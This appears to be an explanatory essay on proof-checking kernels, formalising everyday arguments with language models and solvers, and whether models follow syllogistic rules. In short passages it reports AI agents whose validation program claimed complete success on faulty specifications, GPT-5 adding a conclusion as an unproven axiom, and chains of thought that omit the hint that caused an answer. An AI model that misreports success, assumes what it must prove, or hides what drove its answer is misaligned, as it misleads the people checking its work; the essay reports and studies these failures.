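| Candle | Everything it exports is valid, down to the machine code | HOL4, the formal descriptions of the logic and processor, some C code, the hardware |
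| Lean4lean | Parts of the kernel follow Lean's typing rules; unfinished in October 2026 | The unverified parts, Lean's compiler and runtime, the hardware |
| Con-leche | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory | The set theory, the kernel that checked the proof, Lean's compiler and runtime, the hardware |
| Con-ron | It follows con-leche's algorithm | Con-leche's proof, Aeneas, Rust's compiler and runtime, the hardware |

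Every row still includes hardware. Repeating the check on another machine is an easy way to guard against random faults, but an attack is harder to rule out. Max gives the example of Rowhammer, which exploits the physics of memory chips to change data that a program should not be able to access.

Lean now includes a command that runs a proof through the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. This takes little effort for an ordinary project, but the largest AI-written proofs are harder to check this way. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of using external kernels does not scale to developments of that size.

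### Checking the checker

The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. This looks circular, since that kernel's bugs were the reason for writing con-leche. If the kernel still has an unknown bug, it could in principle have accepted a faulty proof.

But for that to happen, the consistency proof would have to contain a step that exploits the bug. Triggering the bugs of July and August took unusual, deliberately built input, which a proof written in good faith is unlikely to contain. Claude wrote this proof, so supervision matters, but users can also run the proof through nanoda, or rerun it whenever somebody repairs the official kernel. Running it through con-leche would add much less assurance, because an unsound con-leche might accept a bad proof about itself.

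Another kernel always needs its own reasons for trust, so a machine can never have checked everything. But with con-leche's proof, a sceptic no longer has to look for mistakes in thousands of lines of kernel code, and can concentrate on the theorem's statement, the set theory it assumes and whether several different programs accept the proof. Lean's developers are now simplifying the official kernel, so the theorem needs maintenance too. Breitner updates con-leche and its proof with each change to make sure that no new hole appears.

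The formal description of what a checker should do can also be wrong, and then a correct proof certifies the wrong behaviour. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports an example from outside Lean. AI agents built verified checkers for the answers of automated solvers, which engineers use to prove properties of programs. One part of the system relied on a formal description of AIR, a language between the program and the solver. Independent reviewers examined this description six times before the developers settled on a final version, and four times they found it faulty. The agents' own validation program had reported complete success every time.

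In one review, the trusted program that read the input and the program that checked the solver's answer split a specially written symbol in different places. They therefore processed two different problems, and the system certified an answer to one as if it settled the other. No further proof about either program alone would have exposed the mismatch. A reviewer found it by constructing an input that the two programs parsed differently, and the developers now keep that input as a test that the system must reject.

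## Can reasoning in ordinary language be checked this way?

A kernel can check an everyday argument only after someone has translated it into a formal language, and most of the difficulty lies in the translation. Suppose a company has the policy "Contracts worth more than £50,000 need a second signature." A manager reads a cleaning contract that costs £20,000 a year for three years and concludes that it needs a second signature. Most people would accept this at once. A solver, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from formal premises, would not. It would describe a situation in which the policy holds, the contract costs £20,000 a year for three years, and the contract is worth only £20,000. To rule that out, the argument needs a premise that the manager never stated:

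1. If a contract is worth more than £50,000, it needs a second signature. (premise, from the policy)
2. The cleaning contract costs £20,000 a year and runs for three years. (premise, from the contract)
3. A contract is worth its yearly cost times the number of years it runs. (unstated premise)
4. The cleaning contract is worth £60,000. (from 2 and 3, by arithmetic)
5. The cleaning contract needs a second signature. (from 1 and 4)

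A kernel can verify lines 4 and 5. A person still has to accept that line 1 matches the policy, that line 2 matches the contract, and that no other clause makes an exception. Line 3 is the most doubtful. If the company's finance department counts only one year's cost, line 3 is false. In that case the derivation is still valid, but it gives no reason to believe line 5.

### A model translates and a solver decides

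In two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, a language model translated the premises and the conclusion into logic, and a solver checked whether the conclusion followed. Logic-LM could use several formal languages and had the model revise faulty translations. LINC had the model translate the same problem several times and used the solver's most common result.

Models have since become much better at writing formal text. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, recall that in 2024 GPT-4 could produce both a translation and a working proof for only 10 to 15 percent of problems. They gave 303 short logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and Lean compiled 87 to 99 percent of the results. Some of these contained no proof, because a model could also answer "uncertain". When the models could choose their answer and chose true or false, they were right 94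 to 98 percent of the time.

A right answer doesn't show that the translation was right. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, warn that a solver can reach the correct verdict from incorrect formulas. They also point out that one sentence can have several good translations. "Every student passed some exam" could be translated using a relation of passing between students and exams, using a single property, "passed some exam", or with grades included. All three are defensible, but the single property can't be used to reason about which exam a student passed.

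### Checking a model's answer step by step

VeriCoT, which Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, describe, checks a model's written chain of thought one step at a time. (Whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer is a separate question.) For each step, it does the following:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, reusing the vocabulary of earlier steps where it can.
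2. A solver tests whether the formula follows from what is already established, or contradicts it.
3. If neither is the case, the language model proposes extra premises, taken from the source text or from common sense.
4. The solver tests whether those premises are consistent with the earlier ones and are enough to support the step. If they aren't enough, VeriCoT marks the step as ungrounded.

In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and a document grants a benefit to children under 21 who live with a parent. The chain of thought includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". Nothing before this step connects age with birth year, so VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

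Feng and colleagues mistakenly write that if the step had been "Charlie is at most 15", this premise would contradict it. The premise means only that Charlie is no older than 18, so he could be 15 or younger. A solver would find the step unsupported but not contradicted. A contradiction would require the added premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which makes Charlie at least 17. Using a solver avoids misjudging what a premise implies, which is easy to do even in a four-line example.

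VeriCoT accepted far fewer chains of thought without the extra premises. The share fell from 45.2 percent to 3.3 percent on ProofWriter, a set of artificial rule puzzles, and from 15.2 percent to 0.6 percent on questions about tax law. Ordinary reasoning evidently leaves a great deal unsaid. But a language model supplied the missing premises, and a second model, acting as judge, found only 83.9 percent of the common-sense premises in the tax cases acceptable.

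### Checking answers against a written policy

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks service tests a chatbot's answers against a company's rules. As An, Bayless and colleagues explain in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the service translates the rules into a formal version once, in advance, so that experts can inspect and correct it before anyone relies on it. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the answer separately. A solver compares their translations, and by default the service validates a claim only if all of them agree.

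Their example is a park with a $50 admission fee. In the low season the fee is 75 percent of that. Seniors get a 40 percent discount but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credit at 60 cents per dollar, in blocks of five, and use it for up to half the fee, but doing so caps their discount at 25 percent. A 10 percent tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no.

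Without credit, the chatbot is right:

- The fee is $37.50, less 40 percent, plus $10, which comes to $32.50.
- With tax, the senior pays $35.75, which is 35 cents too much.

With $15 of credit, the chatbot is wrong:

- The fee is $37.50, less 25 percent, plus $10, which comes to about $38.13.
- The senior pays $9 for the credit and about $23.13 in cash, a total of about $32.13.
- With tax, this comes to $35.34, which is within the budget.

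The solver found the second possibility and reported that the chatbot's answer didn't follow from the policy. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, models from 2025, both judged the answer valid.

However, the result depends on how one phrase is read. An and colleagues apply the tax to what the visitor spends, including the price of the credit. If the tax were 10 percent of the $38.13 fee and the other rules stayed the same, the senior would need $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. The solver can't determine which reading is correct.

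The table compares results for VeriCoT and the Amazon service. For VeriCoT, "correct" means the final answer was right, even if some steps were wrong.

| Checker and material | Accepted by the checker | Correct among all answers | Correct among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCoT, rule puzzles | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% |
| VeriCoT, biomedical questions | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| VeriCoT, tax law | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
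| Automated Reasoning checks, statements about policies | 10.6% | 67.0% | 94.4% |

On the puzzles, whose sentences are already close to formal logic, VeriCoT's acceptance of an answer was strong evidence that the answer was right. On the biomedical questions, the answers it accepted were right only about three percentage points more often than the model's answers as a whole.

An and colleagues say that their service exceeds 99 percent "soundness", by which they mean the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals, rather than soundness in the logician's sense. A program that approved nothing would score 100 percent. The service made 1,689 decisions and approved 179 statements, 10 of them wrongly, so about one approval in 18 was mistaken. It also failed to approve 962 of the 1,131 valid statements. For comparison, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the same statements with extended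 thinking and no solver. It approved 671, of which 49 were wrong, or about one in 14. The formal method's approvals were slightly more reliable, but it made only about a quarter as many.

### From a typed sketch to obligations

VeriCoT has to extract logic from a model's prose. In *ProofSketcher*, Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026) have the model write a plan in a small formal language instead. Each part of the plan includes a goal, the facts it uses and a method, such as splitting into cases or arguing by contradiction. The plan may contain gaps, but each gap must be marked with the exact formula that will fill it, which is why they call the plan a *typed sketch*.

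A small kernel then turns each part into *obligations*, statements that need proof. Suppose the company requires a second signature on new contracts above £50,000 and on renewals above £30,000, and nobody knows whether the £60,000 cleaning contract is a renewal. The model's sketch could simply say "split on whether it is a renewal". The kernel would produce two obligations:

1. Assuming that the contract is a renewal, show that it needs a second signature.
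2. Assuming that it is not a renewal, show that it needs a second signature.

The kernel generates both cases from the word "split", so the model can't leave one out. The kernel can prove an obligation with its own rules or pass it to an outside solver, which must return a certificate for a trusted program to check. If the first obligation fails, the kernel reports where and why, such as a missing lemma. The model then edits only that part, and the kernel keeps its proof of the second.

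Kommuru and colleagues at first count only the kernel, the certificate checker and the store of finished proofs in the trusted base. They later add the code that translates obligations for outside solvers and warn that such code is a common source of subtle unsoundness.

ProofSketcher was tested only on mathematics. It solved 92.2 percent of the problems in miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, and 44.6 percent of those in ProofNet, which pairs informal mathematics with Lean statements. We can infer little about contracts from these results, because ProofSketcher starts from a formal goal and someone would still have to translate the company's policy first.

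### Facts that come from tools

Everyday arguments also depend on facts that a model may get wrong or invent. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes a system that lets such facts into a Lean proof only if they come from a tool. The model chooses a query about a table of data, and ordinary code runs it and adds the result to the Lean file as an axiom. The model writes the proof and may write the statement to be proved, but it can't add axioms of its own.

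The tool's result describes the table, whereas the user's question is about the world. A second kind of axiom, which Ren calls a *lift*, connects the two. One of Ren's examples asks which US state has the highest rate of HIV infection in a table:

1. Row *r* has the highest number in the incidence column. (from the tool)
2. Row *r* has "Alabama" in the state column. (from the tool)
3. If a row has the highest number in a column, the state named in that row has the highest value. (lift for this table)
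4. Alabama has the highest incidence rate. (from 1, 2 and 3)

If the model names another state, Lean rejects the proof. If no lift covers the question, there is no proof and the system gives no answer.

This restriction stops a model from overriding its evidence. Ren changed Egypt's population in one table to 12 and asked whether Egypt or Yemen had more people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up both numbers, received 12 for Egypt and about 25 million for Yemen, and still answered Egypt. Ren's system answered Yemen, which is correct according to the table but false in the real world, so a proof can still reach a false conclusion if its source is wrong.

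A wrong lift could also make Lean certify a false answer. Claude drafted the lifts, a second AI model reviewed them, and Lean checked that they were well formed. Ren looked for recurring faults in each batch but did not edit individual entries.

On 120 questions with formal statements prepared in advance, the system got every answer right. The same model with the same tools but no proofs got 114. The result changed when Sonnet had to translate the questions too:

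| Outcome with Sonnet as translator | Questions out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 101 |
| Different answer, from a defensible reading that the system had recorded | 5 |
| Different answer, because of an error in the benchmark | 2 |
| Wrong answer, from a mistranslation that Lean accepted | 4 |
| No answer | 8 |

The complete system gave fewer correct answers than the model with tools alone, but anyone who doubts an answer can see which reading of the question and which table entries it is based on. With the stronger model Opus as translator, two mistranslations got through. Ordinary questions would probably cause more, since Ren's pipeline chose these 120 for being unambiguous.

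### Valid derivations of the wrong claim

Suppose the company's policy had been "A contract needs a second signature *only if* it is worth more than £50,000." Under this policy, smaller contracts don't need one, and larger ones may or may not. A translator who overlooks "only" would write line 1 of the original derivation, "If a contract is worth more than £50,000, it needs a second signature." Every later line would still follow, so the kernel would certify that the cleaning contract needs a second signature, even though the policy doesn't support that conclusion.

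The four mistranslations that Lean accepted in Ren's test are of this kind, though they involve other words. For a question about how many hurricanes occurred in September, Sonnet's translation counted only entries that were exactly "September" and missed entries such as "September 1979", so Lean certified the answer 9 instead of 19. For a question about the average value of the top five oil and gas companies, the translation dropped "top five". For another, about mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it dropped the country, although Sonnet had noted that the country was there.

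A mistranslation can also lead to the right answer, which makes it harder to notice. In one of Kim and colleagues' problems, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last Summer Olympics. The argument needs an unstated rule that whoever wins the most medals at a place wins the most at the Games held there. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as "the United States won the most medals in the last Olympics", which is the conclusion. Lean accepted the one-line proof, and the answer, "true", was correct. GPT-5 translated the premise properly but couldn't find a proof, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", so it would score lower than DeepSeek-R1 if only the answers were marked.

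An axiom audit is less useful for ordinary language than for mathematics. A Lean proof in mathematics should depend only on three standard axioms, so an extra one stands out. In an everyday argument every premise is an axiom, and someone has to compare each with the original text. Kim and colleagues could detect the axioms GPT-5 added because they had fixed the translation before asking for a proof. In 59 of the 105 cases of added axioms that they classified, GPT-5 had assumed the conclusion. Comparing the translations before and after the proof did not expose DeepSeek's error, which was already in the first version. When each model wrote the translation and proof together, Kim and colleagues found no systematic attempt to exploit the gap between the text and its translation.

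Longer texts are even harder to translate. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), language models produced 3,000 translations for a demanding test called LongFaithCheck. A solver couldn't read 1,288 of them, and about 60 percent of those it could read did not match the reference translation. Only 692 of the 3,000, or 23 percent, matched, compared with 66 to 74 percent on three simpler sets of problems. When other language models judged the translations, one from the Mistral family rejected only 4.8 percent of the incorrect ones, and one from the Phi family rejected 10.5 percent.

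### Missing premises, vague words and exceptions

Some of the difficulty is in the original text, so even a perfect translator wouldn't remove it. When an argument leaves out a premise, a solver can show that something is missing but can't tell which of several possible premises the speaker had in mind. The manager might have meant that a contract's worth is its total cost, or might have known of a separate rule for cleaning contracts, and either premise would make the conclusion follow. If the manager isn't available to ask, whoever adds a premise is partly writing a new argument.

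Vague words force a similar choice. If a lease requires "reasonable notice", a formal version must either replace the phrase with a number, say 30 days, or keep "reasonable" as an undefined property and add the premise that this tenant's notice was reasonable. With the number, the kernel certifies a conclusion about a 30-day rule that the lease doesn't contain. Keeping "reasonable" is more faithful to the lease, but the added premise assumes the point that the landlord and tenant are likely to dispute.

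Rules with exceptions cause a different problem. Suppose the company adds a sentence to its policy: "Renewals need only one signature." People understand that this overrides the general rule. But if a translator writes both sentences as universal rules, they imply that a £60,000 renewal both needs a second signature and doesn't need one. Every conclusion then follows from this contradiction, just as every statement followed from 2 + 2 = 5.

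Such contradictions occur in practice. Kim and colleagues found seven problems with contradictory premises in FOLIO, a widely used set of logic problems written and translated by experts. A checker can guard against such contradictions by testing whether the premises are consistent before it accepts anything that follows from them. VeriCoT runs this test on each new premise.

The translator could write the exception into the rule: a contract worth more than £50,000 *that is not a renewal* needs a second signature. But then the derivation needs another premise, that the cleaning contract is not a renewal. A person would normally assume this if the contract didn't mention renewal, but in first-order logic it doesn't follow from the omission. An and colleagues point to Catala, a programming language for statutes that has general cases and exceptions built in. Its users write the law directly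 in Catala.

### Is partial checking still worth having?

Defenders of these systems can reply that a formal version of an argument needn't capture everything to be useful. It can expose a hidden premise or catch an invalid step even if the rest of the argument stays informal. Good evidence supports this. The solver found the visitor's second way into the park, and VeriCoT's extra premises gave reviewers specific statements to accept or reject.

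The best test of the reply comes from arguments that people wrote. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) examined 386 plain-English derivations that accompany FOLIO problems and whose writers had noted which premises each step relied on. A language model translated the steps, and a solver checked them against those premises. Only 202 of the derivations (52.3 percent) passed.

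Most of the failures were minor. Of the 230 steps that did not follow from the premises cited, 191 did follow once the solver could use all the premises in the problem. In those steps, the writers had reasoned correctly but had not cited every premise they needed. Ansari and Liza read the other 39 steps and found 21 errors of reasoning, 11 errors of translation and 7 errors in the dataset. They also read 50 of the steps that had passed and found unfaithful translations in four of them.

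The check did find mistakes that people had overlooked in a dataset that researchers use to grade AI systems. But only 21 of the 230 errors it reported, about 9 percent, concerned bad reasoning, so a failed check usually did not mean that the argument was bad. The system in *LeanSide* (2026), which used Lean to check mathematical proofs that students had written in ordinary language, had a similar problem. It accepted few bad proofs, but it reported an error in 11 of the 56 that were fully correct.

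Revising arguments to fix the problems VeriCoT flagged mainly made them easier to verify and did little to improve the answers. When Feng and colleagues gave a model VeriCoT's feedback and let it revise, the share of arguments that passed rose by 8 to 15 percentage points on the three sets of questions. The share of correct final answers fell by 1.7 points on the puzzles and rose by 0.6 points on the biomedical questions and 1.4 on tax law.

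These results support using the method to raise questions for a human reviewer much more than they support letting it decide alone. It makes most sense when people will apply the same rules many times, as with a refund policy, because one careful review of the formal rules then serves thousands of cases. Each new question still needs its own translation, and agreement between translators does not guarantee that the translation is correct. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of logic problems in Chinese, warns that two independent translations can share a misreading and still agree on the answer.

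Its developers therefore test translations with concrete cases. To find out whether a formal rule is too strict, they remove it and look at the situations this newly allows. If the original text also allows one of them, the rule is too strict. For the signature policy, removing line 1 would allow a £60,000 contract with a single signature. A manager who can't read logic can still say whether the company would accept that contract.

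## Do learned models follow rules that a kernel could check?

When a language model only translates a policy into logic, a solver draws the conclusion, and a kernel can check the solver's steps. Most people instead ask the model for the conclusion directly, and it is much less clear what a kernel could check in that case.

Given an argument of the form Celarent, the toy kernel for Aristotle's syllogistic runs its `celarent` function, and a log of such calls is a derivation. A language model given the same argument turns the words into lists of numbers, passes them through dozens of layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a probability for each possible next token. A model with 14 billion weights does roughly 28 billion of these operations for every token, and none of them is labeled as a use of Celarent.

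In principle a kernel could check all of a network's arithmetic, but that would prove only that these weights turn this text into the word "valid". The same proof would work for a network that answers "valid" to everything. It is more useful to know whether a network's answers depend on the form of the argument, as Aristotle's rules do. Syllogisms are a convenient test because they have few forms and logicians mostly agree on which ones are valid.

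### Believable conclusions

People tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion. Many will accept the argument "All students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays." Far fewer will accept "All students read, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors." Both arguments have the same invalid form.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested whether belief affects language models' judgments of logic as it does people's. They wrote new syllogisms with believable conclusions, unbelievable conclusions or nonsense words, and gave them to several hundred people and five models, including Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. Both people and models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable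 conclusions. The largest effect was a tendency to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. The syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models.

Most of the models also responded to logical form. But a rule like Celarent applies whether or not its conclusion is true, so a system that only applied such rules could not show this bias.

Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, used unrelated terms, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, to keep prior beliefs from affecting the answers. They combined all 64 possible pairs of premises with 30 sets of terms to make 1,920 problems, and compared PaLM 2 models with 139 people from an earlier experiment. Each problem offered eight conclusions and "nothing follows". On the 27 pairs that yield a conclusion, the best model was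 right about 75 percent of the time and people about 50 percent.

The models almost never answered "nothing follows", the correct answer for the other 37 pairs. A model that scored 75 percent on the 27 pairs and zero on the rest would score about 32 percent overall. The failure was partly due to how the models were questioned, since a different procedure could get them to give that answer.

Some of the models' mistakes resembled people's. Given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. Aristotle rejected this pair of premises with his example of men, animals and horses. The conclusion that does follow is that some chemists are not artists, but only 3 percent of people's answers gave it. PaLM 2 models of every size also did very badly on this problem.

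### Inside a small model

A model might still contain something like Aristotle's rules, obscured by other habits. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for them in GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019 with 345 million weights. They gave it the text "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the scores it gave to C and B as the next word. Then they copied internal numbers from one run into another to find which parts of the network made the difference. They found a mechanism with four stages:

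1. Early layers favour B, because "all A are" was followed by B earlier in the text.
2. Several *attention heads*, the parts of the network that move information between words, detect that B occurs twice.
3. Another head lowers the score of the repeated term, B.
4. Later heads carry the result to the end of the text, where C now beats B.

When the researchers disabled these heads, performance fell. When they disabled all the other heads instead, performance on the letter puzzles recovered completely. Performance did not recover completely on puzzles with real words and false premises, which suggests that other heads were adding knowledge about the world. Replacing the subject A, which has no bearing on the choice between B and C, made almost no difference with letters but a large difference with words.

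Lowering the score of a repeated term gives the right answer for Barbara, but it is a different procedure from applying Barbara. If all A are B and all C are B, it doesn't follow that all A are C, or that they aren't. Yet B is again the repeated term, so the same mechanism would presumably favour C. This mistake wouldn't appear in the accuracy figures, which cover only valid forms, but the figures do show that the model's abilities bear little resemblance to Aristotle's reductions.

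| Form | Aristotle's proof | GPT-2 Medium's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Barbara | None needed | 67% |
| Celarent | None needed | 59% |
| Cesare | One conversion, then Celarent | 8% |
| Camestres | Celarent, with a conversion before and after | 4% |
| Darii | None needed | 43% |
| Datisi | One conversion, then Darii | 84% |

Guessing between the two terms would give 50 percent. A reasoner who proved Datisi from Darii would be unlikely to score twice as high on Datisi as on Darii. The scores for Cesare and Camestres are so far below chance that the model must have been consistently biased toward the wrong term. In Camestres, the model was probably copying, since the premise "no S is M" begins with the same words as the conclusion.

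Some newer small models did much better. Llama 3.2, with a billion weights, was right 100 percent of the time with letters, 81 percent with true premises and 70 percent with false ones. Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion, scored 100, 99 and 90 percent. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen also suppresses the repeated term, but at a different place in the text. Two models can therefore give the same answers to the letter puzzles but compute them differently.

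### Larger models and written reasoning

For *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. The table gives Qwen3-14B's results on the syllogisms they kept for testing.

| Argument | Answering at once | After a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 97.3% | 95.3% |
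| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 97.1% | 99.9% |

Without written reasoning, the model mostly went wrong by rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions. With it, the bias almost disappeared.

The bias remained inside the network. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the model's internal numbers over the arguments it called valid, and subtracted the average over those it called invalid. The difference is a direction in the space of possible internal states. They computed a second direction the same way from statements the model called true or false, and the two directions were similar. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, their similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64, compared with at most 0.13 for the unrelated concepts used as controls.

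Adding or subtracting the truth direction in certain late layers reversed the model's judgements of validity, even when it had written out its reasoning first. Such directions could also reduce the bias. In the larger Qwen2.5-32B, an adjustment cut the average effect of belief from 35 percentage points to 7, though overall accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. The function `celarent` can't be adjusted this way because it doesn't use the truth of the conclusion.

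Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that training data explains the overlap. Most valid arguments that people write also have true premises, so models are trained on few examples that separate validity from truth.

### Perfect scores in 2026

By early 2026, the best systems made almost no mistakes on short syllogisms. SemEval, a yearly competition for language software, included a task on separating logical form from content in 12 languages. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), entrants had 960 English syllogisms for training, divided evenly between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable ones. At least nine of the 35 ranked entries got all 191 items on the English test right.

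One of the nine came from Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.43 percent when it judged the arguments itself. The score rose to 100 percent when Gemini instead rewrote each argument in a standard form, such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A", and an ordinary program looked up the form in a table of the 24 valid ones. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also got a perfect score using a table of this kind.

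The division of labour helped a small model much more. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights. On their practice data, it judged 84 percent of arguments correctly by itself, and 96 percent when it translated them into logic and a theorem prover decided. When the model judged its own translations instead, it was right on only 79 percent, so it could often translate an argument that it could not judge correctly.

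Large models barely need the help. *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unnamed commercial model answered all but one item on the English test correctly, or 99.48 percent.

The official ranking exaggerated small differences. It divided accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + *c*), where *c* is the measured effect of belief, in percentage points. A single mistake could raise *c* from 0 to about 1 and cut a score from 100 to about 58. By simulating unbiased models that made random mistakes, Kartáč and colleagues found that only four entries had a belief effect too large to be chance.

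### What a perfect score leaves open

A model that wrongly judges one argument in a hundred has about a 15 percent chance of getting 191 right in a row. That error rate might be fine for a chatbot, but a long derivation needs sound rules, which have an error rate of zero. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent, a 100-step derivation has only a 37 percent chance of being free of error.

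The answer key can also be wrong. One argument in the English test has the premises that no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, and the conclusion that some vehicles are bikes. The answer key marks it invalid, so a system had to call it invalid to score 100 percent. Gemini called it valid, which Muhamad and colleagues attribute to the model's preference for plausible conclusions. But the conclusion follows from the second premise alone by Aristotle's rule of conversion, as long as bikes exist, and the organisers had confirmed that the task assumes its terms are not empty. Kartáč and colleagues discuss an argument of the same form about birds and animals. They call it logically valid but not a proper syllogism, because its conclusion repeats the term that the premises share.

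A system can also get a perfect score without a program that looks up forms. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained networks on syllogisms that a program generated from rules. Their team got every validity judgement right in two other parts of the competition, one with irrelevant premises mixed in and one in several languages. The networks didn't necessarily learn the rules that the program used to generate their training data.

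One way to test whether a model has learned inference rules is to leave out of its training data something that a reasoner with the rules could work out alone. *Testing the limits of logical reasoning in neural and hybrid models* (Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, 2024) applies this test to four kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind today's language models. A network received 78 premises and a hypothesis, and had to select exactly the premises needed to prove the hypothesis, or none if it didn't follow. Average accuracy was between 93 and 98 percent.

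They then removed each of seven types of inference in turn from the training data and tested the networks on the missing type. Accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero for six of the types, and to between 7 and 19 percent for the other. Yet the types overlap, and a reasoner could build some of the missing inferences from the remaining ones. The networks also failed on short inferences after training only on long ones. For example, given the chain "all *a* are *b*, all *b* are *c*, all *c* are *d*", a network might select the right premises to get from *a* to *d* but fail to do so for *a* to *c*, which is part of the same chain.

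These networks learned only from artificial premises, so the result is weak evidence of how Gemini would do. But it does show that a network can score above 90 percent on new examples without having learned a general rule. These networks had learned the kinds of case they saw in training, and the usual test could not reveal this because it draws its questions from the same kinds.

### Networks built to reason

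Some researchers avoid the problem by designing networks whose structure guarantees a certain kind of reasoning. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that produces logic circuits, which combine inputs of 0 or 1 two at a time with gates such as AND and OR. There are 16 possible gates, because two inputs have four combinations and a gate can give either output for each. The network's weights set the probability of each gate and connection, and the network draws a circuit at random from those probabilities.

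They prove two main results. The network draws a properly formed circuit with probability 1, whatever its weights are. And for any function from a fixed number of 0s and 1s to a single 0 or 1, a large enough network can be given weights that make it draw a circuit for that function with probability as close to 1 as one likes.

Neither result shows that training will find those weights. Suppose a contract needs a second signature if it is worth more than £50,000 and is not a renewal. A badly trained network could produce a circuit with OR where the policy has AND. The circuit would be well formed but would compute the wrong policy. Someone could find the fault by checking all four combinations of the two inputs. For a larger circuit, a SAT solver could search for a case in which the circuit and the policy disagree. If there is none, the solver could write a log for a checker to verify.

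In the experiments, ordinary networks were about as accurate as the circuit network. But only about 10 percent of their internal units took just two values, as gates do, so an engineer could not read a circuit directly from these networks.

*Neural Reasoning for Sure Through Constructing Explainable Models* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2025) describes a neural network that represents each term in a syllogism as a sphere. "Every S is P" means that sphere S lies inside sphere P, and "no S is P" means that the spheres don't overlap. "Some S is not P" and "some S is P" are the respective negations of these. To test an argument, the network moves and resizes three spheres in small steps to look for an arrangement that makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

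For example, it can test whether "every M is P" and "no S is M" imply "no S is P". Using circles on a flat page for simplicity, put M and P at the same centre with radii 1 and 5, and put S, with radius 1, at a distance of 3:

- M is inside P, because 0 + 1 is at most 5.
- S and M don't overlap, because the distance of 3 is at least 1 + 1.
- S is inside P, because 3 + 1 is at most 5, so "no S is P" is false.

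Like Aristotle's man, animal and horse, these circles show that the argument is invalid. They serve as a certificate that anyone can check without trusting the network.

A verdict of "valid" has no such certificate. The network gives this verdict when its search for a counterexample fails. The search must fail for "some S are M, no T are M, so some S are not T", because a counterexample would need S inside T and T apart from M, with S overlapping M, which is impossible. But a poor search can also miss a counterexample that exists, so Dong and colleagues prove that one round of their procedure always finds an arrangement if there is one. Accepting a verdict of "valid" means trusting that theorem and the program that carries out the procedure.

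The network classified all 256 forms correctly, 24 as valid and 232 as invalid, in each of nine tests with spheres of 2 to 3,000 dimensions. The 24 valid forms include ones such as Darapti because a sphere always contains something, so no term can be empty.

This guarantee depends on the network not learning the task from examples. It needs no training data, and people designed the order in which it moves the spheres. When Dong and colleagues had the network check GPT-4o's answers and send corrections, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 82.4 to 84.8 percent. The theorem covers the spheres but not what a language model does with the feedback.

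### Does a chain of thought show what produced the answer?

VeriCoT and similar systems can test whether each step a model writes follows logically, but not whether the model relied on that step to produce its answer. If the written steps were the process that produced the answer, checking them would also check that process.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had very probably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using the hint, and corrected the results for answers that would have changed by chance.

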